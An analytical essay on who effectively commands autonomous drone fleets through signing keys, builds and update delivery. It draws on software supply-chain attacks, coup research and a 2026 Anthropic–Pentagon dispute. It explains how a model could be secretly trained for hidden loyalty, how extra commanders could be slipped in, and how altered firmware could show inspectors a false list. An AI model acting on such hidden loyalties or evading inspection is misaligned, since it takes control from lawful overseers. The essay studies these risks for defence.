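Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose making the mission plan a digitally signed file. A planner writes the usual operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a machine can apply, such as a boundary or a deadline. The approving officer then signs the plan. Before launch, the rules are loaded onto a separate chip inside the drone, which checks each manoeuvre and blocks any that breaks them, with or without a radio link. If the link stays down, the drone's authority to act ends at the limits in the plan. The person who signs those limits is therefore acting as a commander, and the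 signature serves as the order. The chip would also restrict people who sign flight software, because new software could not take the drone out of its area unless someone also changed the chip's rules.

The proposal treats the chain of command similarly. An officer who delegates control issues a credential whose authority cannot exceed a set ceiling, so authority shrinks at each step down. Revoking a credential cancels all those derived from it. Anyone who can alter the top entry could therefore alter every entry below it. Nobody has fielded this system. Blycha and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional search and rescue flight and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

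New model weights also raise a legal problem. International humanitarian law requires a review of each new weapon before use, and Blycha and colleagues argue that updating or retraining a model in the field should trigger another, because the weapon is no longer the one that lawyers reviewed. They propose registering the exact state of the approved model and periodically checking the drone's model against it. A US directive already calls for repeat reviews after large changes. It was due for an update by September 3, 2026, but in late November Blycha and colleagues could find no public evidence that the Pentagon had issued the update.

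### What a signer needs besides the key

To change what a drone does, someone needs a file that works on that model, a valid signature for the file, a way to get it to the drone, and a drone that will install it. Different people usually control these. The manufacturer writes the software, an office signs it, a depot distributes it, and a unit in the field connects the drone. Kalu and Davis count each party that handles a file as one more that the recipient has to trust. Their count is two when a producer hands software directly to a user, three when it passes through a central store, and four when someone copies it from the store and carries it further, as armies do for isolated networks.

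A person with only the key can sign files but has no directive power without help, because they have no working file to sign and no way to deliver one. If an office holds the only copy of the key, it can veto every update by refusing to sign. A thief with a second copy has no veto, because the office can go on signing as before.

The closest public case to an attacker having only a signing key involves DigiCert, a company that issues certificates linking signing keys to the names of software makers. According to Daily Security Review's *Signed, Sealed, Stolen*, attackers got into customers' orders for these certificates and used some of the certificates to sign malware. By April 17, 2026, DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attackers. The attackers didn't need access to a software maker's build system or update service, because they had their own programs and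 Windows computers will run programs from almost anywhere. Someone with a stolen key could do much less to a drone that accepts files only from its army's depot.

Someone with both the signing key and the build system, which turns source code into finished software, can make a working file and sign it, but still depends on others to deliver it. That may be a weak constraint if the depot forwards any file with a valid signature. In the SolarWinds compromise, the attackers needed only control of the build, because the company itself signed and delivered the altered software.

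### SolarWinds and other altered builds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of programs that large companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In October 2019, intruders tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. SolarWinds at first dated the break-in to September 4 of that year (Krebs on Security, 2021), but later reported in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before the test.

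The intruders planted a program on the build system that swapped in an altered file while Orion was being assembled. The stored source code stayed the same, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. The intruders also made sure that the swap caused no errors and left no trace in the build logs. SolarWinds then signed the result and posted it on its update site, as it did with every release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public account of the attack, dated one signature to March 24, 2020. FireEye published it 264 days later, on December 13.

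The added code was a backdoor. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then contacted the attackers, who could use it to copy files, run programs, restart the machine or switch off its services. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The attackers could not use the backdoor against customers who had installed the affected version on a server without an internet connection.

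The attackers who compromised SolarWinds chose what its signed software would do without needing a copy of the signing key. The people responsible for signing could have refused to sign the release, but they had no reason to. In a drone fleet, directive power over signed software can likewise belong to whoever controls the file just before someone signs it. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results, so an intruder would now have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

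In a similar attack, installers for DAEMON Tools, a program for mounting disk images, contained a backdoor from April 8, 2026, and carried the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, found them in early May, after several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. The attackers used the backdoor to collect information about the machines, then sent further malware to only about a dozen of them, in government, science, manufacturing and retail. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8398* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, attributes the altered files to a break-in at the developer's build or distribution systems. Users downloaded the installers from the official website rather than receiving them as automatic updates.

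Automatic updates delivered Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of Android tablets. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that attackers had inserted it during the firmware build, and that the infected files carried valid signatures. On one model, the infected firmware dated back to August 18, 2023, two and a half years before the report. Of these cases, Keenadu is the most similar to a compromised drone, because it infected the maker's own firmware for a portable device with a camera and a radio.

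### Control of delivery

A person with the signing key and the delivery channel, but not the build system, would struggle to produce new flight software or retrain a model. Target libraries and lists of commanders, however, are short data files that can be written without the build system. This person could write a new one, sign it, send it, and choose which drones received it.

An attacker who controls the delivery of updates needs no signing key if devices do not check signatures, or check them on only some files. On November 2, 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to access the storage where the makers of cPGuard, a security program for web servers, kept their updates. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that about 2,950 servers installed a fake update in little more than 70 minutes and ran it with full control of the machine.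 The company did not know how the attacker had obtained the credential. In January, a similar attack on the makers of the antivirus program eScan delivered a malicious file to hundreds of machines, even though Kaspersky found that the file's signature was fake and invalid.

AOMEI, which makes Windows backup software, left a narrower gap. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, found that the program did not authenticate two configuration files it fetched from the company's server. Between April and July 2026, attackers altered these files for minutes at a time, causing some users' machines to download malware. The researchers' company warned AOMEI in June. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting its files on the way to customers,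 and that the attackers struck at least twice more.

These cases involve ordinary computers, most of which are always online. Drones may go days without a link, and soldiers may carry updates to them by hand, which would slow both an attack and its repair. The cases are still relevant to who holds the veto. If a drone did not check signatures on its target library, the courier with the memory stick could change the library even if the custodian refused to sign.

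### CrowdStrike and one faulty file

Someone who controls the signing key, the build system and the delivery channel can change the software on any device that will accept the file. The security company CrowdStrike was in that position in July 2024, since its own staff wrote, checked and sent the updates to its Falcon software. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

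CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. This caused no crashes for five months because every rule the company sent out accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. On July 19 the company sent a rule that checked for a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the rule because it was also built to expect 21 values.

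The file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, the number of Falcon installations online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

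CrowdStrike did not intend the outage, and a signature on the file could not have prevented it, because the company itself had approved the contents. The machines stopped and did nothing else, so the outage had the effect of an unintended veto. A hostile signer with the same access could have disabled as many machines.

CrowdStrike points out that the rule was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". This mattered for testing because each new version of the Falcon program went through Microsoft certification with the rules then in use, but certification could not cover rules written months later. Weapons reviewers could miss a target library in the same way, since they might test a drone's software thoroughly with one library and have no opportunity to test it with the next.

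The company had also sent the rule out without first trying it on a small group of customers. It now releases such updates in stages. Customers can also choose when and where to install them, which gives each customer a veto it lacked in July 2024.

### A fleet of 1,000 drones

The following example uses invented figures to show what different uses of a signing key would do. Suppose an army has 1,000 reusable drones that look for three types of military vehicle. Half of the targets they find are trucks, 30% are armored cars and 20% are rocket launchers. The fleet averages 50 missions and 20 attacks a day. The drones install validly signed files overnight, and each drone's area and time limits last seven days. One office signs everything. In each case below, a member of its staff misuses the key and has enough access to get the file delivered.

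If the signer withholds a routine software update, the depot notices within hours, but all 1,000 drones fly as before. If the signer instead withholds the weekly limits, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the week, about 143 drones lose their authority to attack each day, and after seven days none of them can attack. The difference comes from the default state, which is what a weapon does when no new code or signature arrives. The drones keep running their existing software, but their limits expire. Commanders would notice the expired limits on the first day, and the signer could not use them to send a drone anywhere.

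Suppose the signer instead removes rocket launchers from the target library, and the average falls from 20 attacks a day to 16. If attacks occur independently, the normal daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a day with 16 attacks looks ordinary. Over five days an officer would expect 100 attacks with a standard deviation of 10, and would see about 80, which is two standard deviations low and the first good reason for suspicion. An officer who counted attacks by type would notice sooner. With four attacks on rocket launchers expected each day, the chance of a day with none is less than 2%, and the chance of two such days in a row is about 1 in 3,000. Even then, the officer might conclude that the enemy had moved its launchers.

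Adding a target type would be easier to notice and much worse. If the signer added civilian fuel tankers and the drones came across one on every tenth mission, they would attack about five tankers on the first day. The army would probably find out that day, when it saw a tanker burning. A supervisor who watched each attack might stop some, but would have to act after the drone selected a target and before it struck.

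Adding a name to the list of commanders would not change any of the day's 50 missions, so the army could not detect it by counting attacks until the new commander gave an order. To find it sooner, someone would have to read the list from a drone and compare it with the approved one. If nobody did this routinely, the name could go unnoticed for as long as the SolarWinds backdoor did, or longer.

If the signer instead removed the real commanders from the list, the army would notice as soon as a drone rejected an order, possibly within minutes, but could not recall the drones already in the air. The signing office could normally send out a corrected list, unless the signer had also replaced the firmware's public keys. The drones would then reject everything the office signed, and technicians would have to collect and repair them by hand. According to SecurityWeek, the eScan attackers did something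 comparable by changing users' machines so that they no longer received eScan's updates.

Releasing files in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, would help with only some of these cases. Suppose the army sends each new file to ten drones for three days before the rest receive it. A file that stops drones from starting would then disable ten drones instead of 1,000. But in three days, ten drones out of 1,000 fly, on average, only one or two of the fleet's missions. They would be expected to miss about 0.1 attacks on rocket launchers in that time, so nobody would notice the altered library. Flying the ten drones over a test range with all three types of vehicle would expose it on the first flight. An added commander would go undetected in both the staged release and the range test.

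### Refusing a repair

Refusing to sign a software update can also lead to deaths. Suppose engineers discover that, in low sunlight, the drones mistake a kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, causing one wrong attack in every 400 missions. The manufacturer writes a fix, but the custodian declines to sign it for 30 days. At 50 missions a day, the fleet flies 1,500 missions in that time. On average, that would result in about four wrong attacks, with a 98% chance of at least one.

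Unlike refusing an unlock code, refusing to sign the repair leaves the weapons usable, with a known fault. The custodian has added no instruction to the software, but the commander must now accept the wrong attacks, keep the drones on the ground when the sun is low, or ground them altogether.

Delay can still be right, because a repair may contain a fault of its own. CrowdStrike's faulty rule had passed its checks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the repair makes wrong attacks ten times as common, and that the army would need four days to notice and withdraw it. A faulty repair would then cause five wrong attacks, so installing it untested would cause half a wrong attack on average, as many as the known flaw causes every four days. A custodian who can reliably find such faults in two days should take the two days, but would need some other reason to hold the repair back for a month.

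The custodian could refuse the repair for political reasons. Suppose the flaw makes the drones fail to recognize the vehicles of one militia that the custodian sympathizes with. Refusing the repair protects that militia, almost as if the custodian had written an exception into the target library. This power is narrower than the power to write the exception, because the custodian can only preserve mistakes that the authors happened to make, and the commander can still send crewed aircraft. Its abuse would also be harder to prove, because a changed library leaves a signed file behind, while a custodian who refuses a repair can say that it needed more testing. It is not obvious that the White House memorandum of June 2026 forbids suppliers from declining to improve a system.

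## When does control of signing amount to command?

Someone who holds a signing key, and can also write and deliver software, could make an army's drones attack new targets or lock out the officers who command them. This is a latent command, an unofficial and unused ability to direct a force, gained through a technical post. A small latent command, such as the ability to misdirect ten drones for an hour, could kill people, but the army would still follow its generals. Someone who could turn enough of the force against the government might be able to replace the government. Until now, anyone who wanted to do that has needed soldiers to cooperate.

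### What coups have needed from soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire and officials to carry out policies, and that any of them may refuse an order they think is wrong. The three researchers expect AI to remove this check once machines can fully replace soldiers. A head of state might openly use the position of commander-in-chief to press for weapons that follow presidential orders. In one scenario, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. A company could also secretly train a model to serve its chief executive while appearing to serve the army.

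A signer could come close to either result without training a model. If the drones keep their list of accepted commanders in a signed file, the signer could give someone open control by replacing the list with that person's name, or secret control by adding the name to the list. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names foreign enemies, company staff and politicians already in power as people who might seize an automated army. It adds that cyber-attacks would appeal to an enemy because they can transfer control of weapons to the attacker, whereas other forms of warfare only disable the weapons.

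In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how people have seized power without such machines. He used a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is neither a battle nor a vote among officers. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

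Suppose a colonel who commands a battalion thinks a coup will succeed with probability p. In this invented example, being on the winning side is worth 1 to the colonel, opposing a coup that succeeds is worth −2, and joining one that fails is worth −4, because the penalty for treason is heavier. On average, joining is worth p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 and opposing is worth (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p, so the colonel does better to join if p is more than 62.5%. If the colonel also detests the plotters, their victory might count as a further loss of 3, but the colonel would suffer that loss whichever side the battalion took. The threshold therefore stays at 62.5% unless this one battalion is likely to decide the outcome.

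Plotters therefore try to raise p by seizing a radio station and announcing that the army has already joined them. If enough colonels believe the announcement, it becomes true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook.

The same process can defeat a coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts Singh's analysis of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters spread word that many officers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

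### The step a signer could skip

A signer who controlled the drones would not have the Moscow plotters' worry, because drones do not need to be persuaded. The signer could also skip recruiting the first units, the step at which plots leak. If each person a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of informing the government, approaching 20 officers gives a 64% chance that at least one does. With two accomplices the chance is about 10%.

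The signer would still have to deal with everyone else. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a secretly loyal 10% of the force would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Human colonels might do nothing because they saw armed drones over the capital, heard no one object, and raised their estimate of p. The signer could also cause some of the inaction directly by withholding files that the government's remaining drones need to keep operating.

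The colonels would probably be harder to win over than in an ordinary coup. Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have the connections to make their claims believable. Few colonels would believe an unknown engineer who announced on television that the army had changed sides.

Machines would also lack a protection that human plotters have. Singh's interviews suggest that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to waste their soldiers' lives or shoot at their countrymen. A loyal battalion that hesitates to fire on fellow soldiers may not hesitate to shoot down drones.

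Some people stay loyal regardless of who they expect to win. Orbach criticizes Singh for dismissing ideology, and gives the example of Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers occupied parts of the city with more than a thousand soldiers. Some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and no one who mattered could support it any longer. Even if the rebels had hijacked drones that ignored the emperor's order, the generals they needed to win over would still have obeyed it.

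Two more cases count against relying on a show of strength. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that the plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messages and had confused the senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized television stations, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone while crowds surrounded their tanks.

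Seven of the eight coup attempts Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and all eight involved human armies. His evidence supports the claim that a minority can win by appearing to have won already, but it is weaker support for the claim that a technician with a minority of machines could do the same.

### Who really decides what gets signed

A signer can have more power than the organization chart shows, even without planning a coup. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For example, top executives can overrule division heads but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

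In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects would do. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who succeeds picks their preferred project. If only the subordinate succeeds, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, since it is probably worth something and a blind choice could be much worse. If both fail, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

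The model fits an army in which a custodian chooses which of several candidate files to put forward and a general can refuse them. Suppose the general's staff have a 5% chance of understanding the files well enough to judge them, and the custodian has a 90% chance. The general then makes the real decision 5% of the time and the custodian 85.5% of the time. If the custodian's favorite file is worth 90% as much to the general as the general's own choice would be, the general gets about 82% of the best possible result with hardly any work. If it is worth only 50% as much, the general gets 48%, but still does better to approve the files unread than to approve none.

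A general gains less from checking on a trusted custodian. Understanding the files is worth 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, to the general when the custodian's preferences are close to the general's own, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 0.55, when they are further apart. The general therefore has less reason to check on a custodian who has been reliable for years, but a patient custodian who planned to betray the general would also take care to be reliable.

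Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a waiting update has 90% of the best file's value, and reviewers have a 10% chance each day of finishing their check. If they finish, the general can switch to the best file and gain the missing 10% on each remaining day. Each day of waiting loses 90% of a day's value and gains, on average, 1% of a day's value for each day the update will stay in use. The check is therefore worth starting only if the update will stay in use for more than 90 days, so a general following this reasoning would approve a file of weekly area limits without reading it.

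Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favorite project always does the boss some good, which is reasonable for a product launch but not for a weapon. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the file hides a hostile change, and that the harm would equal the value of 10,000 days of normal use. The expected harm is then ten days' value. A day of checking has a 10% chance of preventing it, so it saves one day's value on average. That is more than the 90% of a day's value lost by waiting, so even the weekly file is worth checking. How much real authority a custodian has therefore depends on whether superiors take the possibility of betrayal seriously enough to pay for reviewers, and on whether those reviewers could recognize a hostile change.

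Real authority is common in organizations and mostly harmless, because the boss can take it back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assert that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only the top of the organization has formal authority. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who is harmed by reversing a decision, and who therefore does so only when letting it stand would be worse. Grounding a fleet in wartime does a lot of harm, so a general might put up with minor misuse.

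But Baker and colleagues' assumption can fail for weapons. If a signer has replaced the public keys that the drones use to check files, the drones will still accept the signer's files after the general dismisses the signer. Real authority becomes command when superiors cannot reverse the signer's actions before they achieve their purpose.

### How many people a signer would still need

According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The risk from automated units therefore depends mostly on their share of the forces that could reach the capital in the first hours. A country with 5% of its army automated would be in danger if those units guarded the government district, and much safer if they patrolled a distant border.

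Some armies have already made substantial progress towards automation. Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, reports that Russia has fielded fully autonomous combat drones, and that in one demonstration a single operator controlled more than 200 drones. At that ratio, 2,000 drones need the cooperation of only ten operators, whereas any member of a force of 2,000 soldiers might refuse orders. The United States is moving more slowly. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists eight bottlenecks in its adoption of AI and autonomous drones, including cultural inertia, testing requirements and oversight.

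Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts that machines will take over the fighting "tooth" of armies while people move into a "tail" of maintenance and training. Those people can still refuse to charge the batteries or load the munitions, and small drones soon become useless without servicing. Small drones also can't arrest a minister or hold a building for a week. With present hardware, a signer with a drone fleet could kill or frighten people, but would need soldiers or police to take over a government's offices. Forethought's argument depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Forethought says would require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025.

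If separate offices hold the signing key, the build system and the delivery channel, a conspiracy to misuse them needs at least three people instead of one, and anyone recruited might report it.

AI may reduce that number again. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a 2026 reply to Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models like Claude Mythos shrink the "minimum viable coalition" for a disruptive attack. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly. A signer with such a model could break into the build system instead of trying to corrupt the colleagues who run it. The argument is plausible, but the reply offers no numbers to support it and doesn't cover how well weapons networks would withstand such attacks.

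The reply then disagrees with Forethought about the main near-term danger. It puts less weight on a model seizing power than on a handful of companies deciding who may use such models. Anthropic gave early access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. The reply praises this but notes that no agreed framework governs the choice of partners. It argues that people planning a coup would try to pressure or infiltrate whoever controls access. A signing office would also be a target, and might be easier to pressure because it is smaller and less well known. Aghion and Tirole suggest testing for this kind of power by finding out whom the rest of the organization courts.

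### Finding the change in time

A latent command is useful to a plotter only if it goes undetected until the plotter wants to use it. The larger the force a signer prepares, the sooner the army is likely to find out. Suppose a signer has secretly added a commander to some of an army's 1,000 drones, and every week inspectors read the list of commanders on ten drones chosen at random. If the signer altered 100 drones, there is a 35% chance that one inspection misses all of them, and about a 1.5% chance that four in a row do. If the signer altered only 20, the chance that four in a row miss them all is 44%.

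These figures assume that the drones show inspectors accurate information. A signer who controls the firmware could make an altered drone display the approved list. Inspectors would then have to read the memory chip directly, which takes longer and which an army would probably do less often.

People in the field could stop some misuse even if nobody at headquarters had noticed it. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. The switch helps against misuse by a signer only if no signed update can disable it. A removable battery would meet that condition, but a soldier could pull it out only while the drone is on the ground.

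Units could also refuse updates, but a sergeant who connects a drone sees only that the signature is valid, so has no particular reason to refuse. Making units wait a week before installing each update would give someone else time to find a problem, but it would also delay fixes.

Some researchers want weapons that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow for disobedience like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Forethought proposes training autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders. This would constrain a general but hardly a signer, who could install a model that did not refuse.

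It would also require developers to apply such rules to military models. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models directs them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this constitution does not govern the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense.

Once an army discovers the misuse, it can replace the key, but each drone still accepts the old one until it receives the change. If each drone connects to the depot at random times, once every three days on average, about 720 of 1,000 drones would still accept the old key after one day, about 370 after three days and about 100 after a week. Infrequent connections delay the signer's file just as much, but the signer can start distributing it weeks ahead, while the army cannot respond until it notices something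 wrong.

Expiry dates help the army here. If a drone's authority to attack lapses after seven days, a signer who loses the key also loses control of the drones within a week, unless the signer removed the expiry check beforehand.

### Whether one use would be enough

Visible misuse of a signing key is likely to lead to its replacement, so a signer can expect only one good opportunity to misuse it. That is enough for sabotage or an assassination. It might be enough for a coup, if Singh is right that the outcome depends on what officers believe in the first hours. Officers who joined because they expected the coup to succeed would then have their own reasons to keep it going, and the plotters could continue without the key.

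Plotters who seize power also need people's cooperation to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread that it could not run the country. He thinks very capable AI might let future plotters replace the people who refuse to cooperate. To do that, they would need to control far more than the weapons.

A signer might also hope to use the key only as a threat. Nuclear custodians can bargain with a veto because it still works when everyone knows they have it. A signer who threatens to use a secret ability to redirect drones could lose that ability, because the army can then ground the fleet, replace the keys and arrest the signer. The threat would work only if the signer could carry it out before the army could respond, or if the army needed the drones too badly to ground them, as it might well in the middle of a war.

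### When the order to sign comes from above

Because custodians are also employees, an army can screen them, require two people to be present at every signing, and record each file they sign and who was on duty. These precautions make a lone rogue custodian unlikely to seize power, and the history of coups supports this. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which officers or other elites used force or the threat of it.

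Someone who can order the custodian to sign faces fewer obstacles than the custodian does. A president or chief of staff can also direct the developers who write the software and the depot that delivers it, and can prepare the change over months without hiding the work. Nobody would revoke the key, because its use would look authorized. Forethought counts heads of state, senior officers and leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

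Davidson told Filan that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but that elected leaders have dismantled the limits on their own power in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary. He added that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law, but that current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

A custodian can guard against a leader like that by refusing to sign a file that would turn the drones on the legislature, a veto of the kind Arkhipov used aboard the B-59. But a custodian is a weaker safeguard than an army of people, because a president who needs only one signature can dismiss the person who refuses and appoint someone else, while a president who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry about thousands of possible refusals. Precautions against rogue custodians weaken the safeguard further, because an office that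 watches its staff closely enough to catch a traitor can also quickly identify and replace someone who is stalling on principle.

A government cannot easily avoid this conflict. To guard against rogue signers, it might fill the signing office with its own supporters, which would reduce that risk but make it easier for the government's leaders to misuse the keys.

Forethought proposes dividing control to address both risks, so that no one person can direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to give orders through them. Alternatively, large groups could accept orders only when several officials approve, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends that several independent companies supply the weapons, using AI from more than one developer.

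Approval rules don't divide control if one office signs the software for every weapon, because that office could rewrite the rules in all of them. Even if three offices each signed for a third of the force, any one of them would control far more than the 10% that Davidson thinks could be enough. This division works only if the other two-thirds would act against the misused third instead of waiting to see who wins.

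### What would settle the question

No coup in Singh's dataset involved autonomous weapons, so both sides are extrapolating. Those who think that signing amounts to command would have to show, for a particular army, that the files one office signs reach enough armed machines near the seat of government, that a hostile change could stay hidden until it was used, and that the remaining human units would probably stand aside. An exercise could test the first two points. Forethought recommends that AI developers have a team try, under realistic conditions, to insert secret loyalties into their models. Similarly, an army could ask a team with the signing office's ordinary access to add a harmless extra commander to its drones and see who notices. Whether colonels would stand aside is harder to test, because people in an exercise know they won't face trial for what they do.

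The danger is small only if an army can cut off a signer faster than the signer can act. An army could test this by revoking its own key without warning its units and counting the drones that still accept the old one a day later. If 720 of 1,000 still do, revoking misused keys would give little protection against a coup that takes an afternoon. Revocation also wouldn't help if the head of the army gave the order to sign, because nobody in that army would be trying to revoke the key.

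## What happened when armed forces feared that a supplier could refuse or alter its software?

The custodians described so far work for the government whose weapons they can stop or change, so a general or a minister can dismiss them. Armed forces also depend on software from private companies and allied governments, whose staff they cannot dismiss. In 2026 the US government accused one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, of seeking a veto over military operations, and the two sides argued in two federal courts about what powers the company had. Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose language model and does not steer drones, but the dispute is relevant to signing keys because both sides had to state what a supplier can do to its software before and after delivery.

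### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the first of the two lawsuits, gives the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

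Pentagon users of Claude had to accept a usage policy from its developer, Anthropic. The policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

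On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of national security systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the label treated the company as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential.

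Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case in California and another in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

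### What the Pentagon feared

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael described several of the company's powers as a single danger, though they work in different ways, and the government's lawyers relied on different powers as the cases went on.

| Alleged power | What officials feared | What the evidence showed | Kind of power |
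|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting uses by contract | The company would have a say in whether an operation could go ahead | The limits existed, but the company could not enforce them technically or see whether users kept to them | A veto that depends on the customer's compliance |
| Reaching a model already in use | The company would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war | The company had no access to deployed models, and the government offered no evidence that it did | A veto if it could only disable the model, directive power if it could change it |
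| Shaping the model before delivery | The company would build in hidden biases, backdoors or refusals | The company trains the model, so it has this power, but nobody produced evidence of misuse | Either, depending on what it builds in |

### Limits in a contract

The usage policy gave Anthropic no way to stop a military unit from using Claude for a prohibited purpose. The company would probably not have known about such use, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If it had found out, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but none of that would have halted an operation in progress.

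Michael made a more serious charge, that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. He later said under oath that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where company leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibited use. Such a call would put a private company in a position like that of someone who holds an unlock code, since a commander would have to wait for its answer. But the company was offering a way to get exceptions, and without it the prohibited use could not have been approved at all. Lin's order records no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

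Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to his sworn statement, the executive raised the matter with a software vendor that supported the operation. He did not say whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or objected on moral grounds, and he identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

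How much a contractual limit matters depends on how easily the customer can switch suppliers. Suppose Claude is worth 100 a month to the Pentagon without limits and 95 with the two limits. The best rival is worth 70 a month for the first six months, while staff adapt, and 90 after that. If the Pentagon considers only usefulness, it will keep Claude and accept the limits. If it also subtracts 10 a month because a supplier is setting limits, Claude is worth 85, which is more than the rival during the changeover but less afterwards. The Pentagon would then order a replacement and keep using Claude in the meantime.

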